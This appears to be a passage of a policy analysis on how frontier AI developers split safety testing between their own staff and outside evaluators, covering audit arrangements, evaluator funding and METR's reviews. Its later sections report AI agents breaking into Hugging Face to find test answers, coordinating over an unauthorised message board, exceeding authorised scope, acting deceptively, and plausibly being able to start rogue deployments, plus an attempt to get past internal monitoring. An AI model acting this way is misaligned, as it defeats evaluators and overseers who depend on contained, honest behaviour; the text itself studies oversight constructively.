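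The city defended its loose rules on test data by arguing that a rapidly developing field needs flexibility. This is reasonable at the start, when a detailed standard might lock in a poor method. It is less persuasive if officials don't examine how auditors use that flexibility, and the Comptroller's review suggests that the city had barely begun to do so.

Requiring outside auditors created a market for audits and made public some results that employers would otherwise have had little reason to release. But it gave auditors little power over their clients. An employer could still decide that it was exempt, choose an auditor it already worked with, limit the data, or pay for an audit and keep it private.

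The researchers' proposed changes would mostly take those decisions away from the employer. Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by what a tool does, regardless of how much weight an employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file every audit in a public repository and keep old versions available. Groves and colleagues would set standards for auditors and put duties on vendors. None of these changes has had a trial like Gujarat's, so we can only guess how much each would improve the audits.

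## Which safety checks AI developers keep in-house and which they hand out

Employers in New York and large platforms in Europe have to buy outside audits. Frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves how to divide safety checks between their own staff and outsiders, and their system cards, safety frameworks and survey answers show what they chose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) collects this information for nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that urges developers to honour earlier promises to pause, so it isn't a neutral judge. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, each company's grade is the average of seven experts' opinions, based on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The index's record of who tested which model is more reliable than the grades because it draws on what the developers wrote.

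### Who does what at four developers

The table covers the flagship models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Alignment tests look for deception and for goals the developer didn't intend. The developers' own staff also tested dangerous capabilities and alignment, so the outsiders in those rows supplement the in-house testing. UK AISI and CAISI are the British and American government institutes. Dated entries concern other models or later plans, and a dash means the index lists nobody.

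| Function | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | UK AISI | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Irregular, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design |
| Alignment tests | Apollo Research; METR in a longer pilot | UK AISI; Faculty (announced September 2026) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research |
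| Safeguard tests | UK AISI, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | CAISI and UK AISI (2025); Faculty (announced September 2026) | — | Scale AI, Handshake AI |
| Security | CAISI (2025); outside certification | CAISI (2025); outside certification | — | — |
| Review of the company's own risk assessment | Outside review of methods for gpt-oss (2025) | METR's review of the sabotage report (2025) | — | — |
| Release decision | Leadership, which can override the Safety Advisory Group | The company, with a Responsible Scaling Officer | The company; reviewers saw no clear decision-maker | The company; reviewers saw no board power over releases |
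| Internal audit | — | — | None, according to reviewers | — |

Irregular tests cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Google named three firms but didn't say what each tested.

Outsiders appear mostly in the first three rows, which fits Brundage and colleagues' finding that outsiders mostly test models. But the number of outside testers is a poor guide to a developer's overall standing. Of the four developers, Anthropic had the fewest outside testers for its flagship model, and one reviewer remarked on its "minimal external footprint". The Future of Life Institute still gave it the highest grades for its safety framework and governance.

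OpenAI and Anthropic rely largely on in-house checks for one dangerous capability, the ability to automate AI research. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments and on 20 problems that had each taken senior staff at least a day. An outsider couldn't build such a test without seeing confidential code. Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 4.7 partly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched their work. The theory of specific knowledge predicts this pattern. Keeping these checks in-house also means that outsiders can say least about a capability that could speed up the development of all the others.

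Google divided the work differently. Its own staff ran the tests, but they used a published benchmark of research-engineering tasks, and Google developed one of its cybersecurity benchmarks with a third party. When an outsider designs a test, the developer has less freedom to choose easy questions, but it can still run the test badly.

The row on reviewing the company's own risk assessment is nearly empty. The index looked for developers that had commissioned outsiders to check the accuracy of their in-house capability tests or the conclusions they drew from them, and found no mention of this for any of the nine flagship models. An outside laboratory that runs its own biology test can show that its results resemble the developer's, but not whether the developer left out an unfavourable result. Meta came closest, because it hired firms to help interpret and validate its biological tests. Those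 engagements also covered threat modelling and experiment design, so some of the firms may have been validating work they had helped to plan.

Timing also limits outside testers. OpenAI told the institute that they finished testing GPT-5.5 after many OpenAI teams had started using it. OpenAI therefore relied on in-house checks when it decided to use the model internally. This matters because risks such as sabotage can arise before any customer has access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators to cover models during training and internal use, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

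### What the companies' frameworks promise

Of the four safety frameworks, Anthropic's gives outsiders the largest formal role. According to the index, it includes third-party checks on whether the company follows its own procedures and external reviews of its risk reports. Under its framework, Google aims to inform government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This would alert officials to dangers Google has recognised, but it wouldn't help them check for any it has missed.

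A developer can also rewrite its framework, so a clause there on outside review is weaker than a contract with an evaluator, who could at least object if the developer broke the contract. Reviewers noted that all four companies had weakened earlier promises to pause, partly by tying them to what competitors do, though this doesn't show that Anthropic will drop its external reviews.

Every AI developer makes its own release decisions. Few people argue that an evaluator should make them, and one that did would share the blame for a bad release and might become reluctant to report what it had missed. The more practical issue is who inside the company can block a release. Reviewers found that binding authority was weak across the published frameworks.

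### Government institutes

UK AISI and CAISI are a third kind of checker, alongside employees and private evaluators. They appear in the table only under OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) cites the two bodies' knowledge of national security, along with their expertise in machine learning and measurement, as a main reason for the collaboration.

The British institute got unusually deep access. From May to August 2025 it attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, a version of the model without some of its guardrails, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. The institute would find a weakness, OpenAI would fix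 it, and the institute would attack again.

This arrangement is good at finding faults, but it makes the institute partly an adviser. The AI Security Institute says its work is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. When it concluded at the end of the 2025 project that OpenAI's safeguards were substantially stronger, it was partly judging its own advice, as an accounting firm does when it handles a client's internal and financial audits. But it doesn't depend on OpenAI's fees, since OpenAI lists both institutes as having no financial ties to it.

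The institutes still depend on developers for access because the agreements are voluntary. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the US federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, since no state can match its expertise, resources and access. The argument about expertise is plausible, particularly where tests involve classified knowledge. OpenAI also has an interest in federal leadership, because it wants a single national regime.

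### The reasons developers give

The developers' industry body sets out its members' thinking in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It describes three uses for an outsider:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for instance by repeating a test whose result was close to a danger threshold.
- Robustness means testing the same safety claim with methods the outsider chooses.
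- Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

Only supplementation resembles an ordinary outsourcing decision. In the other two cases, the developer may be able to run the test itself but want a second opinion, a motive that the surveys of internal audit didn't measure.

The simplest stated reason for using outside assessors is their specialist knowledge. The forum says outside assessment may help most in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or the experts. Meta's list of biology contractors and the British institute's biosecurity team are consistent with this.

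Credibility is another reason to use outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outsiders protect against "self-confirmation" and that publishing their input builds trust. A developer could guard against its own blind spots by having an outsider report privately, but it can build public trust only if people learn what the outsider found and believe it.

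Safety checks are usually cheaper to run in-house, in large part because of the computing power they need. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI had its own staff train it further to see how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. OpenAI says few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and skills for such an experiment, so it asked outsiders to review the method and evidence instead of repeating the work. Over several weeks the reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others. This kind of review gives the public less assurance than a second experiment would, because the reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's runs, but more than an in-house test that nobody else examines.

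Computing power can also change the result of a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator with too small a token budget may therefore understate what a model can do. In the index's survey, OpenAI, Google and Meta all said they capped outside testers' usage, though at higher limits than the public's.

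OpenAI tries to narrow this gap by telling evaluators how to get the strongest performance from its models. It also asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. Both steps should help evaluators discover more, though they may also pass on some of OpenAI's blind spots. Evaluators can still add their own tests, because OpenAI asks for a baseline rather than a fixed method.

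Some checks are so expensive that nobody runs them for every release. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models. The Frontier Model Forum had coordinated and partly funded an earlier trial, which an outside laboratory ran on models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharing the cost makes sense when several developers can learn from a trial, though they may learn little about newer models from a trial on an older one.

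Speed matters because of the release schedule. Repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time, and the forum warns that outsiders may need a nearly identical model and complete documentation, which are often hard to provide. OpenAI and Google each said that the longest continuous access they gave an outsider before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI had reported more than two weeks for an earlier model, o3, in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, so outsiders' access to its models doesn't seem to have got much longer since, although the models have become harder to test.

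Confidentiality is another reason to use employees. OpenAI makes outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and by default shows them only models and information that it intends to make public. It gives them deeper access when a test requires it. For example, METR and Apollo have been able to read models' reasoning traces since GPT-5.

The companies say less about embarrassment. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists reputational damage, along with security risks and expense, among the drawbacks of letting outsiders check whether a developer keeps its promises. Reviewers may find that a company broke its word, which is worse publicity than a test showing that its model is good at chemistry. This could help explain why developers have handed out so few governance reviews, but the evidence is only circumstantial, since developers are unlikely to give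 embarrassment as a reason.

### Three ways to staff internal audit

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing an internal audit function at a frontier developer and rate the risk of each.

| Risk to | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and credibility | Medium | Low | Low |
| Expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Information security | Low | Medium | High |
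| Cost and flexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements that Gomez and colleagues base on professional standards, earlier writing on AI governance and a few examples. Nobody has compared the three arrangements at AI developers.

If the ratings are right, no developer should outsource internal audit completely, because co-sourcing is at least as good on every criterion. An in-house team is better than co-sourcing only on information security, so the choice between those two depends on how much weight a developer gives it. A developer with extremely sensitive research might reasonably decide that security outweighs the other three criteria.

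However, the comparison has no row for coordination. Gomez and colleagues say the main drawback of co-sourcing is the difficulty of coordinating two groups and settling who is responsible for a finding. Co-sourcing would look less dominant if the ratings included this. The low rating for outsourcing's risk to independence is also generous. The paper mentions commercial conflicts of interest, and Gujarat's auditors were all outsiders. The rating fits how the public sees outside auditors better than how they behave when the client pays them.

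Schuett (2024) was among the first to argue that frontier developers need internal audit. Gomez and colleagues, who build on his work, report that he thought it could provide structured assurance about organisational risks that model tests don't cover. He also expected that audits would slow releases, that few people would have the necessary expertise, and that auditors would struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

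The standard objection to in-house auditing is that it amounts to "marking one's own homework". Having auditors report to the board partly answers this, as long as those recruited from the safety team don't check their own earlier work. But it does little to reassure outsiders who distrust the board as well as the managers. Gomez and colleagues accept much of this, citing surveys in which people trusted external assurance more. They treat outside reviews as a complement to internal audits.

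The case for internal audit is strongest where outsiders are too slow or see too little. An established internal team can do a rapid review in about six to eight weeks, which fits between major releases. An outside firm that first had to negotiate access could easily miss the next release. But internal audit of frontier safety barely exists in the field. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, yet the index identifies no internal auditor of frontier safety at Meta or Google's parent company, both of which are listed.

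### A small supply of evaluators

A developer that wanted outsiders for every check would struggle to find them. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website, but has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It didn't directly evaluate GPT-5.5 because it was short of capacity and had prioritised its longer project with OpenAI.

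Outside evaluators have started to attract more money. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. It raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. But Vals AI mainly measures how well models do professional tasks. Its growth suggests that customers will pay to learn which model is more useful, but does much less to increase the number of people who can test for biological or sabotage risks.

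Developers also use the same few evaluators. Apollo Research worked on three of the four flagship models, and Irregular and SecureBio each worked on two. An evaluator that sees several companies' models can notice when one is unusual, but any mistake in its methods spreads across the industry.

The evaluators also have ties to each other. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent evaluation, and finds names that recur on their boards and elsewhere. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. It also argues that many of the members grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that evaluators have been attacked for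 their closeness to the movement. Common funders are a reason to expect common assumptions about which risks matter, so a second evaluator from the same circle may add less independent scrutiny than it appears to, although common funding doesn't show that anyone changed a finding.

Scarcity affects independence in both directions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the CNBC report whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable finding. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports a similar concern from California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they test. OpenAI's answers to the index partly support this concern. It listed the two government institutes and METR as having no material commercial dependency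 on it, but left out Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio.

A developer that loses a respected evaluator can't easily replace it. METR could decline to test GPT-5.5 and remain one of OpenAI's partners. An evaluator with its own funding and a strong reputation therefore has more bargaining power than a small contractor, but that power is limited as long as the developer is free to release a model without any outside test.

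### When tests reached real systems

In July 2026, models being tested by two outside evaluators went beyond the limits of cybersecurity exercises and interacted with real systems on the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), one evaluator had connected its test environment to the internet by mistake, while the other, UK AISI, had allowed internet access to make the exercise realistic but hadn't told the models exactly how they could use it. Models from other developers were also involved.

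Both evaluators stopped the tests. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it permits internet access or weaker safeguards, how evaluators isolate and monitor the models, and when evaluators must stop a test. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

Stricter rules are reasonable, but they have drawbacks. Evaluators lower a model's safeguards to see what it can really do, and connect it to the internet because attackers would. If developers now refuse to allow either, outside tests will become safer but less informative. Security requirements could also further reduce the supply of evaluators, because small ones will find it harder to pay for secure facilities.

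In-house testing carries security risks too. In the same month as these incidents, during OpenAI's own tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for answers to an evaluation. KEYT reported that OpenAI was strengthening its research and testing environments as a result. The danger came from running very capable models in poorly contained environments, and employees can make that mistake as easily as contractors. A developer that considers security risk only when it uses outside testers will overestimate the benefit of keeping tests in-house. Developers do, however, have more control over their own environments and can repair them without waiting for another organisation.

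### When in-house tests stop a release

In-house checks can lead a developer to hold back a commercial release. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do, and OpenAI apparently based its decision on these findings by its own employees.

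This counts against the idea that in-house testers can only produce the answers their employer wants. It also suggests that they are good at finding problems such as a tendency to exceed instructions, which may show up only in long, varied use. Employees see far more of that use than an evaluator with three weeks' access.

It is less clear how far this decision supports relying on employees alone. The decision came after a summer in which OpenAI's models had caused damage and drawn the attention of Congress, so ignoring another warning would have been unusually risky. The same finding a year earlier might have led to a different decision. The public is also more likely to hear about a shelved release than about a warning that managers overruled, which usually stays inside the company.

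The testers' employer decides what happens to their findings and to the testers themselves. By the summer of 2026, only two of the nine companies in the index, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers found even these policies weak on how the company would investigate a complaint. A policy also does little to reassure employees who see colleagues lose their jobs. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

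## What outside reviewers found inside AI developers, and what they could publish

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR completed a series of unpaid reviews using material that frontier developers don't make public. It did two of them with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR's access ranged from a single document to weeks with a company's internal data, and deeper access didn't always bring more freedom to publish.

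### Checking Anthropic's own risk reports

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The company shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR relied mostly on the company's answers and acknowledged that its methods would not have worked if a developer had tried to game the review.

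Anthropic also shared with METR an unredacted sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR published separate reviews of a February version and the 3 March version. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places. METR also summarised the redactions in the public version. An outside reviewer who has read the unredacted report can tell the public whether the missing passages matter.

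Counting redactions can understate how much a developer withholds. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated R&D, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, but Anthropic's analysis relied substantially on unpublished evidence that readers couldn't check, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

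*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on much less information, all of it from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, and none affected its conclusions. Even an unused veto can lead reviewers to leave out whatever they expect the developer to reject, although nothing suggests that this happened here.

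### Four developers in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally, and whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also described what the models could do, how quickly they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public information to disclose, and then wrote the public report, organising the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

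METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. Testing a single model before release would be a poor way to find this risk, because the risk depends on how a company uses and monitors its agents as well as on what the model can do.

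The companies could not veto the public report, which METR called an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it. However, METR had made several concessions to get them to take part:

- A company could leave the project without METR disclosing it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- A company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
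- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and had sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, as many careful authors would anyway. METR also explained why it had let companies withdraw without disclosing that they had taken part. Four companies completed the process, but because of this option, readers can't tell whether a fifth started it and left.

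The report also includes results from a separate exercise in which an embedded reviewer tried to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. An Anthropic employee initiated that collaboration. This fits evidence from corporate IT departments that outsourcing can start with one manager's priorities, although this employee may simply have wanted a better test.

### The Hugging Face attack

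OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI later invited METR and Redwood to investigate how they had behaved and reasoned.

The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have written their report from incomplete records. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back. The episode also shows the value of letting reviewers see enough to notice what is missing.

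METR published the findings on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs in the test couldn't be broken into in the intended way, which means many agents had an impossible task. This suggests that the test's design was one of the causes, along with the models' behaviour and the weak containment.

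The inquiry had important limits. The reviewers could examine activity only from 7 to 13 July and had seven questions to answer. They couldn't investigate whether the episode was part of a wider pattern. They also couldn't run new experiments on the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

The volume of records was another problem, so the reviewers relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to analyse the transcripts, using tokens from OpenAI that would have cost about $400,000 at public prices. GPT-5.6 had itself played a minor part in the attack, and its summaries tended to be sympathetic to the agents. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The reviewers saw no evidence that this was intentional. Even so, an outside inquiry is less independent when one of the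 developer's models determines which passages the reviewers notice.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the reviewers edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

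Even unpaid reviewers can feel the pressure that DeAngelo described. They worried about the public as well as themselves, since a harsh report could leave people less informed overall if it discouraged later invitations. This pressure is harder to resist than a threat to withhold a fee, because softening the report can seem responsible.

### A pilot review at OpenAI

METR and Redwood also took part in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who worked with an escort on OpenAI's premises and used a company device that stayed there. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting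 its production safeguards, though the researchers hadn't verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary because METR and Redwood had agreed to publish nothing more detailed. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

There is a good reason to keep a detailed account of security flaws private, at least until the developer has fixed them. That reason doesn't justify hiding whether anything was redacted, because knowing this would help an attacker very little. Without knowing it, readers of the summary can't tell whether the reviewers wrote it as they wanted or OpenAI removed the most worrying part. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

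### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

In its most detailed review, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, dangerous capabilities could appear sooner than anyone has prepared for. An outsider can plot the benchmark scores of released models, but much of the relevant evidence concerns models and methods that only the developer's staff know about.

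METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis. METR believed the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely were the company's best-informed researchers on measuring the acceleration in model improvement.

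thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- the history of improvements in algorithms, data and computing efficiency
- the computing power used for training in different areas
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code written and money spent on running AI agents
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them
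- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously

METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. Anthropic declined a small number of data requests. It also redacted METR's detailed description of what it had seen, so the public has only the summary.

The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

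The interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The choice of baseline has a large effect on the estimated acceleration. METR listed an unusually low early growth rate at Anthropic among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. If a normal rate in the example above would have been 13.6 points a year rather than 10, the same recent growth of 19 points would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.4 rather than 1.9, and part of the apparent speedup would be Anthropic catching up.

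Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreement within the team. The limit to well-specified tasks matters because benchmarks favour work with easily checked answers, whereas research often involves deciding which problem to work on.

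### How much of the speedup came from AI

Improvement can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. It attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, with a rough guess of 80%, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading of that guess, AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7, compared with the full increase to 1.9.

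Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. Both the 12 and the 1.9 could be roughly right, because someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a colleague to make a decision. People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. If METR had only interviewed employees, it could have greatly overestimated how fast the models were improving.

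METR didn't see evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This is a good argument for long engagements. It also makes the final view provisional, since a few more weeks or the data that Anthropic withheld might have changed it again.

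### What Anthropic had said itself

Anthropic had already published figures of its own. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's study, reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more.

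These figures look like estimates of one quantity, but they have different definitions.

| | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study (November) | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, relative to its earlier growth, whatever the cause | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Opus 5.5 system card (September), as thezvi reports it | A "speedup", given as a minimum | At least 1.5 |
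| Anthropic's public risk report (August) | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Below 2 |

The system card's figure of "at least 1.5" is consistent with METR's estimate of 1.9 and with the whole of METR's confidence interval. If the card's figure covers only the contribution of AI, the two still agree, because METR's guess that AI contributed 80% of the speedup implies about 1.7. But readers learn much less from a minimum than from an estimate with an interval, because "at least 1.5" would also be true if the real speedup were 3.

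thezvi also mentions a figure of about 1.7 from the system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku, which rose to about 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. This is closer to a like-for-like comparison, and it shows what the deeper access contributed. Anyone using only public models would have missed some of the most recent growth.

The August report is harder to defend. METR could read both the public and private versions. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

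"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but its main effect is to place Anthropic below a threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's staff had the relevant numbers and had discussed the uncertainty candidly among themselves, but too little of that uncertainty reached the public.

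In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters because developers' safety policies often tie new precautions to such thresholds.

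### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

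Anthropic's right to redact non-public information covered nearly all of the study's evidence, because the study was about unreleased models and unpublished methods. In practice, Anthropic could remove almost anything except the conclusions, and METR's only protection was its right to tell readers about the gaps.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day of publication. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for them, which ETV Bharat reproduces in full: the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons. He also promised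 a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

The argument about a roadmap is serious. If a training method doubled the rate of progress, publishing a detailed account of it could be dangerous. But the same redactions would serve both safety and commercial interests, so an outsider can't tell how much of the text Anthropic would have removed if it weren't concerned about competitors.

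The roadmap argument also applies only to publishing the full report, not to showing it to a reader who can keep a secret and doesn't build models. thezvi endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Having a government institute read the report confidentially would be a less confrontational way to get a second opinion on the evidence.

The public needs to see the evidence even if it trusts METR. Investors can rely on a financial auditor's opinion without reading the working papers because auditors follow detailed standards and regulators can inspect their work. Before the study came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss-of-control risk is still young and has no settled methods for measuring it. In her view, people can't develop such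 standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine.

For example, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence from the acceleration study had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. A trusted reader could have reported what clear evidence showed, but other specialists might have interpreted this evidence differently, and only those at Anthropic or METR could see it. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

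### What the public could check

The publication rules are clearest for five reviews from 2026. METR took part in all five, but the terms varied a good deal.

| Review | Developer's control over publication | What reviewers could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | No veto over the public report; could leave silently beforehand and redact its own non-public information | METR noted redactions it judged highly relevant |
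| Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI redacted non-public information | Reviewers disclosed that it had done so |
| Pilot review at OpenAI | Only a broad summary allowed; OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Nothing independently |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Veto and full redaction right | METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
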